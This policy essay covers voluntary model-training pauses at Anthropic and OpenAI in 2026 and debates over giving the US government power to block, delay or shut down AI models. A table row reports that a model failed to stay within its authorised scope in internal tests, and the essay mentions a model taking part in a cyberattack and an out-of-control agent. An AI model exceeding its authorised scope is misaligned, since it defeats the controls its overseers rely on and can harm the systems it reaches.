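Developers have held back models more often than governments have made them do so. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On the same day, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules, Grande (2026) reported.

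| Decision | Reason given or reported | Known role of a government |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (June) | A request from the US government | Direct |
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (August) | Response to the Hugging Face attack | None |
| OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features (September) | The company's own "Critical" risk level | AISI tested the model but could not order limits |
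| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | None |
| Anthropic postponed pre-training (November) | Safety and security below the level it wanted | None |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of government influence. OpenAI delayed the full launch at the government's request, although it had received no public order. Altman said the process wasn't quite optimal. Anthropic's models were still offline when the government made the request, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

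Governments may have influenced the later decisions too. By the end of September, OpenAI faced the FTC, a Senate inquiry and questions from the European Commission, so another incident would have been very damaging. In November the Commission asked Anthropic how it had changed its safety measures, and Anthropic could have cited a delay as a good example. But only the timing supports this explanation, and what their models did in the summer gave both companies enough reason to act even without government pressure.

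Amodei said no safety incident caused Anthropic's delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are joining them. The company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

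Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Giving up that much time makes the delay more credible than a promise would be. Still, Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough, and the delay doesn't stop a competitor from using the six weeks to catch up.

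### Proposals for a legal power

In an essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). He wanted its decisions to be based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. Anthropic could therefore object to the June order without contradicting itself.

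His November essay goes further. He wants Congress to require:

- risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before release;
- tests by government agencies or licensed independent bodies, after which a regulator could ban a release;
- outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's level of access;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses its latest model to train the next one.

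The government could also temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later. They made a much vaguer proposal to limit how far AI should exceed human ability.

Amodei's plan is closer to a veto than to a licence. A licence requires a developer to wait for the regulator's approval, so a slow regulator keeps useful models from the public. Under a veto, the developer can release a model unless the regulator blocks it, so a slow regulator lets dangerous models through. Mandatory testing reduces the risk of a dangerous release only if Congress also sets a minimum testing period.

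US Representative Ted Lieu has co-introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build a way to shut down their AI systems. This could help with an agent that is already out of control, but it wouldn't create a system for approving releases. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues against the idea. Its headline claim is extreme, but a switch that can turn off a widely used model would be an attractive target for an attacker.

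In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado argues that Congress should define when the government may shut down a model. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in November's midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. But none of these proposals had become law by early December.

Anthropic's critics suspect that it wants rules to protect its position. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford testing and licensed auditors more easily than a small one. Congress could limit this advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can build.

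### Would a power to stop releases work?

The case for letting a government delay or stop a release is strongest when a model would give thousands of people a new ability to attack hospitals or banks. Once the model is public, each week of delay in withdrawing it gives attackers more time to use it, and the developer may hesitate because its customers and investors want it to stay available. The power to delay or stop a release would have four serious limits.

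#### Open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Fable 5, anyone could download a model of similar ability between October 2026 and January 2027, whatever the US government did about Fable 5. The 18-day restriction lasted roughly 8 to 15% as long as the lag.

In the 1990s the United States used export controls to restrict strong encryption, but programs such as PGP spread around the world anyway. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares restricting AI models to this failed attempt, but notes that developers keep the leading models on their own servers and that most frontier models need a data centre to run. These differences offer little protection against a hostile state.

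A delay of several months can still be very useful. Even four months is almost three times the median patching time of 43 days. Defenders would have to spend that time fixing the flaws a new model can find, so some of them would need access to the model.

The lag may also depend partly on the controls. If developers of open-weight models use distillation to learn from closed ones, restricting access to a new closed model could slow them down. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, and it would disappear if a foreign laboratory reached the frontier on its own.

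The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain, and argues for better defences. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The malware comparison fits cyber risk better because an AI model, like malware, can be copied by downloading it. If a government has the power to stop a release, that is a reason to use it early and for limited periods.

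#### Harm before release

A ban on release wouldn't have prevented the summer's attacks. The US government persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Amodei proposes assessing models before training and internal use, and putting evaluators inside the companies. This would address incidents like the summer's much better than a release ban, but it would require far more inspectors. A regulator could start with the most dangerous activity, such as cyber tests run with safeguards off, and require proof that the test environment is isolated.

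#### Loss of defensive use

More than 80 cyber security leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the June order. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argued that the order was supposed to stop attackers but had hurt defenders.

The government could avoid much of this harm by exempting vetted defenders. It did so on 26 June, when US organisations got Mythos 5 back, before the public got Fable 5. Commerce could have included that exemption in its first letter and extended it to hospitals and cyber agencies in allied countries. Small, unvetted security firms would still lose access.

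#### Competition between states

If one country stops its developers from releasing a model, developers in another country may move ahead. The June order also gave foreign customers a reason to choose models that the US government can't switch off, and CEPA thinks Chinese companies gained from the order. A government that worries about its companies losing customers may hesitate to use its power even when a model is dangerous.

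Amodei replies that the United States should protect its lead, partly by tracking exported Nvidia chips more closely, so that its companies can slow down without losing it. This could work for a delay of a few weeks, but it would help less with a long one, and it gives China little reason to slow down too.

A rule that treats domestic and foreign users alike would be easier for allies to accept than the June order was. The United States could also share its test results with allies before acting, so that Britain or Germany could decide whether to restrict the same model. To limit the release of open-weight models from China, the United States would need an agreement with Beijing, because no American export rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights.
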